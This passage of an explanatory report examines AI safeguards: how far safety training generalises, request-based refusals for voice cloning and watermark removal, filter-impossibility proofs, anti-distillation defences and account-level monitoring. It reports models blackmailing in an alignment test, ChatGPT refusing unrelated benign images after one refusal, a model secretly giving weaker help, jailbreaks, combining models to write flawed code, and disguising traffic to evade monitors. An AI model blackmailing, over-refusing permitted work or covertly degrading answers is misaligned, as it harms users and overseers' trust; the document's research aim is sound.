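A different set of examples worked at least as well with far less text. In these, the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so it never practised the test situation. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close imitations of the test could make its results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test.

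Similarly, a speech model trained on a few hundred invented bank frauds might score perfectly on new ones while handling other misuse almost as it did before.

Other evidence on how well such training generalises is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten measured failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved the models' behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in long test conversations.

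OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. OpenAI compared training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems with training it on documents about badly behaved ones, during midtraining, a stage between a model's initial and final training. Both led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results could be right. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

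Even if safety training generalised perfectly, a model could still lack the facts it needs to recognise a harm. In the blackmail test, the model had the relevant facts because it was writing the threat. A speech model that reads out a bank's passphrase doesn't know whether the person in the recording agreed. Better reasoning may bring a model closer to the single-exchange bound, but it can't raise it.

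Training on reasons could still help a model notice evidence that it has but would otherwise overlook. For example, a customer might mention that the recording is of his manager and that he needs the clone before she returns from holiday. A model that has learned why consent matters might stop and ask whether she has agreed, even if its training included nothing similar, while one that has learned only to refuse certain phrases would probably carry on.

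### Requests that reveal their purpose

The claim that honest and harmful users send the same request is weakest for visible watermarks, because the request usually says that the user wants to remove one. StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, already includes a question about how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images (*SAFER*, 2025).

Any harm from instructions comes from what they tell the reader, but a clean copy of an uploaded picture is raw material. A model could refuse to give the instructions and still edit the picture, so a good score on a question asking for instructions doesn't show that the model protects photographs.

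The words of an editing request may also reveal little without the picture. In an experiment reported in *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) uploaded an estate agent's watermarked photograph to ChatGPT and asked it to remove the "white text" so that he could see the image. ChatGPT refused, although the typed message mentioned neither a watermark nor copyright.

Developers can check both the text of such a request and the images uploaded with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a separate set of classifiers for each. These classifiers still assess content, and they can work here because a logo across a photograph is visible content.

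Even a request that describes the act doesn't show whether the user has a right to do it. A photographer who has lost her original file might ask a model to remove a watermark, and so might someone who wants to avoid paying for the photo. Refusing both means refusing an honest user, but this usually does little harm. For example, someone who has licensed a stock photograph can download a copy without the watermark from the agency.

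The dilemma is therefore much more serious in some cases than in others. Refusing to clone any voice would take away some people's only way of speaking in their own voice. Refusing every request that resembles Anthropic's sample distillation prompt would turn away the ordinary data analysts the product is meant for.

Names can also reveal a user's purpose. A request for a serving politician's voice deserves more suspicion than a request for an unnamed voice. But as with refusals based on artists' names, this clue is missing when the user supplies a sample instead of a name.

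A model can also ask what the output is for. The answer helps it identify harmful users only if they answer differently from honest ones. Someone who wants a voice recording to steal from a bank account can say it is for an audiobook. The question may still deter people who are uneasy about what they are doing, though it would probably do little against an organised gang. A false answer could also be useful to an investigator later.

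### What earlier messages add

A model can often use earlier parts of the conversation, and some products also give it information from previous conversations. Replacing z in the bound with the whole history never reduces the distance, because a rule can always ignore the extra information, but a model can still use the history badly.

For example, on 14 November 2025, DeVilling ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT, which was then using GPT-5.1. Thirty of them began with the estate agent's photograph. After ChatGPT refused to remove the text, he asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the photograph, and ChatGPT refused that too. He then asked for four unrelated pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, a blue and gold pattern, and a coffee cup on a table. Finally, he asked for a short program to calculate mortgage payments.

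ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 unrelated picture requests, or about 97%. It refused the coffee cup in all 30 conversations. In ten control conversations, which began with the kitchen, it refused none of the 40 picture requests. It wrote the program every time in both groups, so the effect was limited to images.

In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's replies gave the earlier requests as the reason for the refusal. That explanation fits the pattern, but a chatbot may have no information about why a separate filter blocked a picture. DeVilling suggests that the product may have marked the whole conversation after the first refusal, or that the image filter may have received the entire conversation and treated the new requests as part of the old one.

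The control conversations included neither an uploaded photograph nor a refusal, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the later refusals. A third group, with an unmarked photograph and an ordinary edit, would have helped distinguish them. DeVilling also reports that the effect did not fade over about nine minutes, but that finding is less secure because he didn't systematically record times in the first 20 conversations. One person tested one version of one product, and newer versions may behave differently.

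Remembering the attempt was reasonable in principle, because someone who has just tried to remove a watermark is probably more likely than other users to try again. But drawing a coffee cup doesn't help anyone remove a watermark, so these refusals prevented no harm. The experiment included no harmful requests after the first two, so it measured the unnecessary refusals caused by the longer memory but not any benefit.

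The memory also ended with the conversation. Across the 30 conversations, DeVilling saw no warnings and no sign that ChatGPT had become stricter with his account. The restriction therefore most affected a user who made one bad request and then did ordinary work in the same conversation.

A longer account history would give a model better evidence, but the model would have it only if the surrounding product collected it and passed it on. Refusals based on that history would depend partly on a system-level control, even if the model made the final decision.

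### Disguised and divided content

Most of the theoretical proofs that no filter can judge content reliably concern harmful content that somebody has disguised or divided into parts. The argument here is about a different problem, so these proofs support it less than they seem to.

Glukhov and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the formula for an output filter, prove a theorem about disguise. They assume that a model can rewrite its answer according to any reversible rule that the user chooses, and that the filter doesn't know which rules the user can reverse. The proof has three steps:

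1. A forbidden text remains forbidden after such a rewriting, because the user can recover the original.
2. For any text that the filter permits, some reversible rule would turn a forbidden text into it. The permitted text might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise.
3. A consistent filter must then forbid that text as well. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter has to permit everything or forbid everything.

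The theorem describes the worst case. In practice, models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules, and many people who ask for forbidden content don't disguise it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could avoid the problem by allowing only answers from an approved list, though this would make the model much less useful. GPT-4o's preset voices are such a list, for sounds instead of text.

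A cloned voice recording does not have to be disguised, but filtering it and filtering disguised text both require information that the filter lacks. This includes what the recipient of the text can decode, what the recipient of the recording will do with it, and whether the speaker agreed.

A second line of work concerns dangerous knowledge that somebody assembles from harmless-looking answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much a small model could learn in this way from a larger one with safeguards. They used multiple-choice questions about biological and chemical hazards that a safety filter had flagged. If p₀ is the small model's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ its confidence afterwards, the leak is

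p₁ log(p₁ / p₀).

For example, an increase from 0.25 to 0.75 gives a leak of about 0.82, using natural logarithms. In the biology tests with one of the small models, the average leak was 0.95 with harmless-looking questions and 0.43 with a jailbreak, an attempt to make the larger model answer the forbidden question directly. The harmless-looking questions also set off the filter less often, with 0.34 flags per attempt compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The difference in leaks was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

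The 2024 paper proves that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leaks must make the model less useful. One of its defences, for instance, sometimes returns an empty answer at random. This happens because the same facts help honest and harmful users, a dilemma similar to the one in the argument about raw material.

The harm is still of a different type because it comes from what the attacker learns, which a paraphrased answer would also teach. A cloned recording of a bank's passphrase teaches the caller nothing, since the caller already knows the words.

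*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to studying the use of outputs as raw material. The researchers tested whether models could write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw, using 300 combinations of task and flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, never did so, mostly because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded at most 3% of the time because it lacked the skill. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama added the flaw, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

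That was one of the larger gains. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, only about doubled its success rate with Claude's help, from 24% to 50%. An AI model also judged the results, and all the models tested are now old. Still, Jones and colleagues show that a model can contribute to harm without writing anything harmful, and they found that stronger models generally made the combinations more successful.

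Claude's secure program was harmless as written and became harmful only through what someone did with it next. Its value did not depend on form or quantity, since any other secure program that did the same job would have worked as well, and one was enough. A reviewer can look for the flaw in the finished program, but a finished voice clone has no equivalent flaw in its words.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat censorship as a computer security problem, and use access controls and user monitoring as well as filters. That advice suits raw material even better than disguised text, because a perfect decoder would expose disguised text but could not reveal what somebody intends to do with an ordinary recording.

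### How much a request reveals in each case

Refusals are most useful when the request reveals what the user intends and refusing it inconveniences honest users little. DeVilling's experiment is direct evidence only for visible watermarks, which ChatGPT refused to remove. The other assessments in the table are inferences from what the requests contain and the tools people use.

| Case | What a single request reveals | What refusals can do |
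|---|---|---|
| Voice samples | Little, unless the user names the speaker. The words are harmless, and a recording doesn't show consent. | Stop some requests for famous voices, but do little to protect a private person. |
| Biometric templates and face images | Almost nothing for a plain portrait. A request to blend two faces says more, but specialised software can do that without a chatbot. | Very little. |
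| Style imitation | A lot if the user names a living artist, and little if the user gives a description or samples. | Prevent casual imitation of well-known people. |
| Removal of watermarks | Usually the act itself for a visible logo. Little for a hidden mark, which ordinary editing or rewording may weaken. | Help protect visible marks at a low cost to honest users, but do little for hidden ones. |
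| Distillation | Almost nothing, because the collector wants the same answers as a customer. Requests about hacking are an exception. | Hinder the copying of dangerous skills, but not of ordinary ones. |

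## Changing outputs so that they are less useful as raw material

Refusals do little against ordinary distillation, so a provider can instead answer everyone and try to make the answers worse for training a student model without making them less useful to readers. Artists who use Glaze attempt something similar with pictures, but a picture can be changed in ways that nobody sees, while any change to a text changes its words.

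### What a reader can do without

Jiang found that rewording answers gave them almost no protection, and concluded that answers useful to a customer are also useful for training a student model. But Jiang presents this as an observation about one pair of models, and the owl experiment is a reason not to assume it always holds.

A defence has to change something that helps train a student model but that readers can do without. Readers never see the teacher model's token probabilities and may not want the full reasoning trace. A person with one account also has little reason to care whether another account received a similar answer.

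To judge a defence, a provider needs to know how much each side loses. If S₀ and S are the student's test scores without and with the defence, and T₀ and T are the teacher's own scores, the losses are

student's loss = 1 − S/S₀, and customers' loss = 1 − T/T₀.

A good defence makes the first loss large and keeps the second small. The table shows both losses on competition mathematics for the defences Jiang tested other than rewording.

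| Defence | Student's loss | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 1.8% | 23.5% |
| Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| Working removed, leaving the final answer | 53.7% | 83.9% |

In every row, the customers lose more than the student does. Wrong answers mainly lowered the student's conversation score, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten when 30% of the answers were wrong.

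Removing the working was the only change that had a large effect on mathematics. It reduced the student's score from 67.8% to 31.4% and the teacher's from 78.4% to 12.6%. The student's programming did not suffer, perhaps because a program already contains its own logic. The teacher's drop is puzzling because deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't make its final answer wrong. The procedure may also have lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the experiment overstates how much hiding the working alone would help a provider and hurt its customers.

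### Withholding reasoning and probabilities

A provider can hide a model's reasoning trace and still include an explanation in the answer, so most readers lose much less than they would if the explanation were deleted. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning in its o-series models, and that Anthropic did the same for Claude 4. Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning to hinder distillation, and some developers have had to update their software because it tightened that protection.

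Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learn from summaries. An answer clear enough to teach a person how to solve a problem will probably teach a student model something too. Hiding the reasoning trace also makes it harder for people to check how the teacher model reached its conclusion.

Withholding token probabilities comes closer to the ideal, because someone who reads only the text loses nothing. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers once offered these probabilities but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. This mainly hurts developers who used them to estimate a model's confidence. But larger student models gained little from the probabilities in the first place.

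### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the teacher's choice of words. It steers the teacher towards tokens that should make a student worse. The provider doesn't know which student will learn from the answers, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. The provider chooses a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates g, the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters φ would increase its loss on that skill fastest.
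2. It makes a slightly damaged copy of the proxy by moving the parameters a small distance ε in that direction.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider compares how probable the damaged copy and the original proxy find each candidate token v:

   d(v) = (log p_{φ+εg}(v) − log p_φ(v)) / ε.

4. The teacher then picks v with a probability proportional to q(v) · exp(λ d(v)), where q(v) is its ordinary probability and λ is the strength of the defence.

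A positive d(v) means the damage made the token more likely. Training on a token also makes it more likely, so training on this token should move the proxy partly in the damaging direction.

Suppose the teacher is normally equally likely to write "overcast" and "grey", and that λd(v) is 0 for "overcast" and 1 for "grey". The teacher then writes "grey" 73% of the time, or 88% if the provider doubles λ. With λ at zero, the teacher writes as usual.

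A higher λ harms the student more, but it also makes the teacher choose words that would otherwise have had a low probability, so the teacher's own answers get worse. In the original evaluation, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. This is a better ratio than any in Jiang's table, although the two studies used different models and tests. Even at this ratio, every customer gets a noticeably less accurate product.

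Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) raise two practical problems in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. Running a proxy beside the teacher takes considerable computing power and memory, and when they reproduced the method, the altered text sometimes contained nonsensical words, which a customer might notice. The method also assumes that whatever harms the proxy will harm other students.

### How the verdict depends on the attacker

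The original evaluation assumed an attacker who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argued in June 2026 that a claim about a defence means little without a description of the attacker. They describe one with three items:

- The query budget, Q, is the number of requests the attacker can make.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are costly to write, so this can be much smaller than Q.
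- The interface profile, P, covers what the service accepts and returns, such as which settings a user can change, whether the provider summarises the reasoning, and whether it reveals token probabilities.

They then repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the same models on 5,231 school mathematics problems. They considered only strengths of the sampling method at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, since a provider would be unlikely to accept lower accuracy.

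Even under the original assumptions, a slightly more careful attacker recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. The original evaluation had suggested that, at the higher strengths of alteration, the altered answers left a student worse off than no distillation at all, but this was not true at any of those strengths when the attacker was more careful. When the query budget was at least twice the data budget, students recovered almost all of their lost accuracy at the three lowest of the five strengths tested.

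Libon and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a fair query budget. The defence makes more answers wrong, so honest customers have to ask more often. An attacker should therefore be allowed at least as many requests per problem as an honest customer would need. If every attempt had a 70% chance of being right, an honest customer would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average, which gives Q ≈ 1.4 × 5,231 ≈ 7,500. When the budget was calculated this way from the teacher's actual performance, students recovered almost completely at the higher strengths. Strengthening the defence therefore partly undermines it, because it justifies assuming that an attacker will make more requests.

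The interface also affected the students' accuracy. One extra input option, which some providers offer and others have removed, raised it by about 5 percentage points. With the larger query budgets, the option brought accuracy almost back to normal at every strength in the range.

The defence reduces a student model's accuracy by 40% or by only a few per cent, depending on the attacker. The experiment used small models and one type of problem, so the method might perform differently in a commercial service. But the distillers Anthropic described had thousands of accounts and made millions of requests, so the result for the weakest attacker is a poor estimate of how well the defence would work against them.

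### Retrained teachers and rewritten traces

Some defences work without adjusting every token as the teacher writes. DOGe, a method from 2025, fine-tunes the teacher so that its ordinary answers are harder to learn from. This adds little delay, but the provider can't change the defence's strength without retraining, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay say the fine-tuning makes the teacher worse. Trace rewriting keeps the teacher unchanged and uses a model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it, which takes extra time for every answer.

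The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared both with antidistillation sampling. It used a teacher with 72 billion parameters and students with 7 billion, and gave each student 1,000 answers. The table shows the students' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| How the student learned | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
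|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitating answers to generated and follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Comparing the teacher's answers with its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest fall was 3.5 points, and two of the nine combinations slightly raised the student's score. Trace rewriting was the most consistent, but it never lowered a student's score by a full point. Differences this small could easily be noise.

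The benchmark may be too small to show what these defences can do. In a related test with another pair of models, a student that imitated 10,000 answers was about as accurate as one that imitated 100 (60.5% and 60.7%). If students gain little from their teachers even without a defence, adding one can't make much difference. The benchmark is stronger evidence that results depend on how the student learns than that the defences are useless.

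### Sparing honest customers

Two proposals from 2026 try to avoid making the product worse for everyone. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and alters only the random numbers that software uses to choose among likely tokens. Normally, each answer gets independent random numbers. Under this method, the provider groups similar questions and counts how many each account has asked from each group. One customer's third question about quadratic equations then gets the same random numbers as another customer's third.

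Each customer's answers remain as accurate and as varied as before, but a distiller who spreads similar questions over many accounts collects near-duplicates. In the extreme case where every account asks for the same thing, K accounts that each make T requests get only T different answers in total. The theoretical upper bound on the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of the usual 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts making 20,000 requests each, only 20,000 of the million answers are different, and the bound is about seven times as high as it would be if all of them were.

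The measured effects were smaller. A Llama student's score on school mathematics rose from 43.6% to 73.4% when it learned from ordinary answers, but only to 62.7% when it learned from the linked ones. Across five combinations of student and test, the defence removed between 19% and 44% of the student's improvement. For two of the students, the paper's text reports larger reductions than its results table supports. In a separate test with image generators, where the provider can share only part of the randomness, the students' pictures got much worse only when the accounts shared nearly all of it.

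These tests suited the defence because the language experiments used ten versions of each question, which resembles the campaigns Anthropic described. A distiller who covers many subjects would trigger less duplication, and the paper offers no guarantee against one who adapts to the defence.

The claim that honest users lose nothing also holds only when each account is considered on its own. Two pupils who gave a chatbot the same essay question could receive nearly identical essays, and a teacher might accuse them of copying. The paper warns that academic evaluators who use many accounts would see less variety, and recommends giving them separate access.

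Ngo and Chattopadhyay's proposal, from November 2026, changes answers only for accounts that a detector has flagged. It adds steering vectors to the teacher's internal calculations to change how the teacher presents its reasoning. In one style the reasoning digresses to an irrelevant problem before returning to the question, and in another it follows a wrong approach and then corrects itself. The other two styles are informal thinking aloud and heavy jargon. The system switches between the styles at random.

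Earlier research had found that students gain much of their reasoning ability by copying the style of a teacher's reasoning. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, a mixture of the four styles reduced students' accuracy on two mathematics tests by about 6% to 12%, with little effect on the teacher's accuracy. The irrelevant detours were especially disruptive on one test, where they reduced one student's accuracy by 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate with them than with any other style. These results don't contradict Jiang's, because Jiang's rewording kept the reasoning intact.

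However, accuracy does not measure everything a reader values. A solution that digresses into another problem is harder to follow, so a wrongly flagged customer would get a worse answer even if the final result were correct.

The defence also depends on a good detector. Student models did about as well when the provider altered half or less of the training answers as when it altered none, and the effect became pronounced only at 75%. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that a capable adversary can make the altered answers easy to learn from again. They present the defence as a way to raise the distiller's costs.

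### Tracing a student by its watermark

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. If a teacher model's text contains a watermark that favours certain words, a student model trained on the text can learn to favour them too. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites a 2024 study in which the trace remained detectable even when only a small part of the student's training data was watermarked.

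An investigator can ask a suspected student for as much text as the test requires, so even a faint trace may be enough. Suppose half the vocabulary is on the watermark's green list and the student picks green words 51% of the time. By the formula for text watermarks,

z = (0.51 − 0.50) √T / 0.5 = 0.02 √T,

which reaches the usual threshold of 4 at 40,000 tokens. However, a model that never saw the watermark might also use 51% green words, simply because it likes some of them. The investigator therefore needs similar models for comparison.

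A strong trace shows the student probably learned from watermarked text, but it doesn't show how the developer got that text. Customers publish AI answers online, and a developer who collects web pages will pick some up. As more providers watermark their text, new models may normally carry faint traces of several teachers. To show a developer broke the terms of use, a provider would also need account records or other evidence.

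The traces don't appear reliably, either. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks designed to survive distillation, and none reduced the students' accuracy much. The first often left no detectable trace. The second was clear only in the student trained on generated and follow-up questions. For the third, evidence of the watermark was sometimes weaker in students of the watermarked teacher than in the comparison students. These students were trained on only 1,000 answers, so a larger distillation campaign might leave a clearer trace.

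Liu and colleagues also tested two ways of weakening the traces. Both weakened the traces left by the third watermark, but one reduced the student's accuracy by 2 points and the other by more than 9. A distiller may have to give up some of what the student learned in order to hide which model it learned from.

Another risk is false attribution. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, report that distillation can be used to remove or forge a teacher model's watermark. A forged watermark could make harmful text appear to come from the teacher.

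Developers can also look for similarities between a suspected student model and the teacher without a watermark. One method Liu and colleagues tested measures how often the two models choose the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions. It did not reliably rank three distilled students above four unrelated models, so its results would be weak support for an accusation against a company.

### Honesty towards suspected users

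Ngo and Chattopadhyay want their defence to be secret. Distillers who are refused or banned know they have been noticed and can open new accounts. If the provider keeps answering, they spend money collecting data and don't discover that it is poor until they have trained a student model on it.

The objection is that altered answers will also deceive some honest users. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 75% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. About 13 honest users would then receive altered answers for every distiller who did. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the harm to wrongly flagged users for future work.

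A customer who gets a refusal can complain, rephrase the request or use another company's model, but one who gets a secretly worse answer may rely on it. Researchers who evaluate models are especially likely to get such answers, because they send thousands of systematic questions, as a distiller does. If a provider secretly altered its answers to them, their published results would be wrong and nobody outside the company would know why.

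Users can object strongly to hidden limits, as they did in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The safety documentation disclosed that the model would secretly give less effective help with frontier AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which gives the design of AI chips and large training systems as examples and lists steering vectors among the methods. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

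Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics of the policy included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Within two days Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

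The hidden limit did not concern distillation, so the episode is not a case of a company withdrawing a defence against it. The original passage, which Willison (2026) also quotes, contrasts the hidden limit with the safeguards that users could see, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* likewise says that the launch announcement listed distillation among the safeguards.

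Anthropic's reason for secrecy in this episode also applies to distillation. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and affect fewer honest users by mistake. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. Visible safeguards may therefore affect more honest users, but those users know when it happens and can do something about it.

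Anthropic has also used a less visible measure against distillation. Libon and colleagues describe source code from its programming tool, Claude Code, that was reported leaked in March 2026. The code showed that the service could add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. This is milder than deliberately giving a customer a worse answer, but the user still isn't told.

Secrecy matters less for defences that apply to everyone. A provider can disclose that it withholds token probabilities, summarises reasoning or links the random numbers used for different accounts, and customers can decide whether they mind. It could also announce that it alters answers for suspected distillers without naming the accounts. Honest customers would then know about the risk, but one who received a strange answer still couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the provider had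 altered the answer.

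## Controls on accounts, on access and at the point of use

A provider can't ban a distiller, or send it worse answers, without knowing which accounts the distiller controls. One exchange reveals very little about who controls an account, but an account leaves a record of hundreds of exchanges, and a campaign may leave millions.

### How weak evidence adds up

The invented feature from the single-exchange bound, an unusually long prompt, appears in 6% of harmful exchanges and 4% of honest ones. It is almost useless for judging a single exchange, but more useful for judging an account with many exchanges. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 667 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts). If all exchanges are independent, an honest account of that size will contain about 27 long prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1, and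 a distiller's account will contain about 40, with a standard deviation of 6.1.

A rule that flags every account with 39 or more long prompts will then flag about 1% of honest accounts and about 60% of the distiller's. With n exchanges, the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the honest count, is

d = (0.06 − 0.04) √n / √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.10 √n.

The gap is 0.1 for one exchange, 2.6 for 667, and 8.3 for the 6,670 exchanges of ten linked accounts. With a gap of 8.3, the provider can set a threshold that flags only one in 10,000 honest groups of ten accounts but nearly every group that belongs to the distiller.

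The lower false alarm rate matters because distillers are rare. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to one distiller. The rule for single accounts will flag about 14,400 of those and nearly 100,000 honest accounts, so only about 13% of the flagged accounts will be the distiller's. If the provider could sort all its accounts correctly into groups of ten, the pooled rule would flag almost all of the distiller's 2,400 groups and about 100 honest groups.

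Sorting the accounts correctly is the hard part. If only five of the ten linked accounts belong to the distiller, the pooled rule catches the group about two times in three, and when it does, it also penalizes five accounts belonging to honest users.

### Dependence and spreading

Real exchanges aren't independent, because some honest people write long prompts all the time. Suppose accounts' underlying rates average 4% for honest users and 6% for the distiller, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. At a 1% false alarm rate, the rule catches fewer than 10% of the distiller's accounts instead of 60%. Watching each account for longer barely helps, since it mostly measures that person's habits more precisely.

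For a similar reason, pooling helps less than the calculation suggests. The honest accounts that a provider is likely to link also tend to resemble each other. Ten accounts at one company may all use the same long template, so their long prompts are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

A distiller can also spread its traffic across more accounts. If the same 16 million exchanges came from 240,000 accounts, each would have about 67, and the rule would catch fewer than one account in ten. Moonshot's relay of its customers' requests was already spread about that thinly, with roughly 56 requests per account over ten days. The total evidence is the same, though, so a provider that could link 100 of these small accounts would have as many exchanges to examine as with ten of the larger ones.

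Throwaway accounts similarly make it harder to identify guilty accounts from their history. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) studied this problem in fake ratings. It kept the manipulated events the same and increased how often accounts were reused. A score based on each account's history ranked a guilty account above an innocent one 50% of the time with the least reuse, which is no better than chance, and about 80% of the time with the most.

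### How providers link and limit accounts

Distillers often reach American models through proxy networks, which resell access using many fraudulent accounts. In the February cases, Anthropic linked accounts by their IP addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together.

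Banning only some of the accounts in a network often achieves little. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so investigating one campaign can uncover others.

Anthropic also uses traffic classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of distillation. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

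Rate limits cap how much each account can use. If each account is limited to c exchanges a day, a distiller that wants N exchanges in T days needs at least N/(cT) accounts. With a cap of 100 a day, Alibaba's campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of about 3,500. But Moonshot's relay needed only about six requests per account per day, and a cap low enough to stop it would make the product useless to ordinary customers.

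Regional limits, such as Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China, depend on knowing where a customer is. Most accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Limits by nationality are even harder to apply. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

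Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* describes an identity check in which a user photographs a government ID and takes a live selfie, and an outside company, Persona, verifies both. Anthropic can require this when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most.

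An honest customer has to pass an identity check only once, while a distiller with 24,000 accounts might need 24,000 convincing identities. This helps the provider, but not against distillers who use stolen account keys, whose owners may already have passed the check. Anthropic has not published how many distillers its identity checks have stopped.

### What published detectors catch

Companies reveal little about their own detectors, so most numbers come from outside research. Liu and colleagues' benchmark tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two of them recognised a campaign that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. A campaign that drew natural-looking questions from a fixed collection was largely indistinguishable from honest use. The false alarm rates are uncertain because the benchmark set aside only four honest batches to measure them.

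*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose questions are unusual when taken together. The study used real chatbot conversations and added 50 simulated distillers' accounts, each no busier than a typical user's. After finalizing the design, Khilar tested it once on data from 17 later weeks. Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of cases, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none.

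In those earlier tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts the monitor flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so an investigator would still have to look for the rest.

When half of a campaign's questions were disguised as ordinary use, two of the three versions of the monitor caught nothing, while the best one caught between 50% and 96%. Even the best version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% if campaigns were already under way while the monitor was learning what normal traffic looked like.

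The campaigns that escaped every version improved a student model at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did. That figure comes from one very small student model and one mathematics test, so it may not hold for a large developer.

The monitor's most serious weakness for a provider is probably that it has not been shown to work when the distiller holds only a small share of the monitored accounts. In the final test, that share was at least 14%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no version that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. The share in the invented example was 0.24%.

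Honest groups can also look exactly like a campaign. Khilar proves a simple limit on any monitor that uses only the questions. If α is the false alarm rate and such an honest group appears in a share π of weeks, then

detection rate ≤ α / π.

Suppose a provider's honest customers include, in 10% of weeks, a group whose usage looks the same as a campaign's. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch that campaign at most 10% of the time. This limit is most worrying for relays, because the questions they forward come from real users, but it also affects researchers. When simulated evaluators spread a standard mathematics test over three or ten accounts, they set off one version of the monitor about 80% of the time, as often as distillers did.

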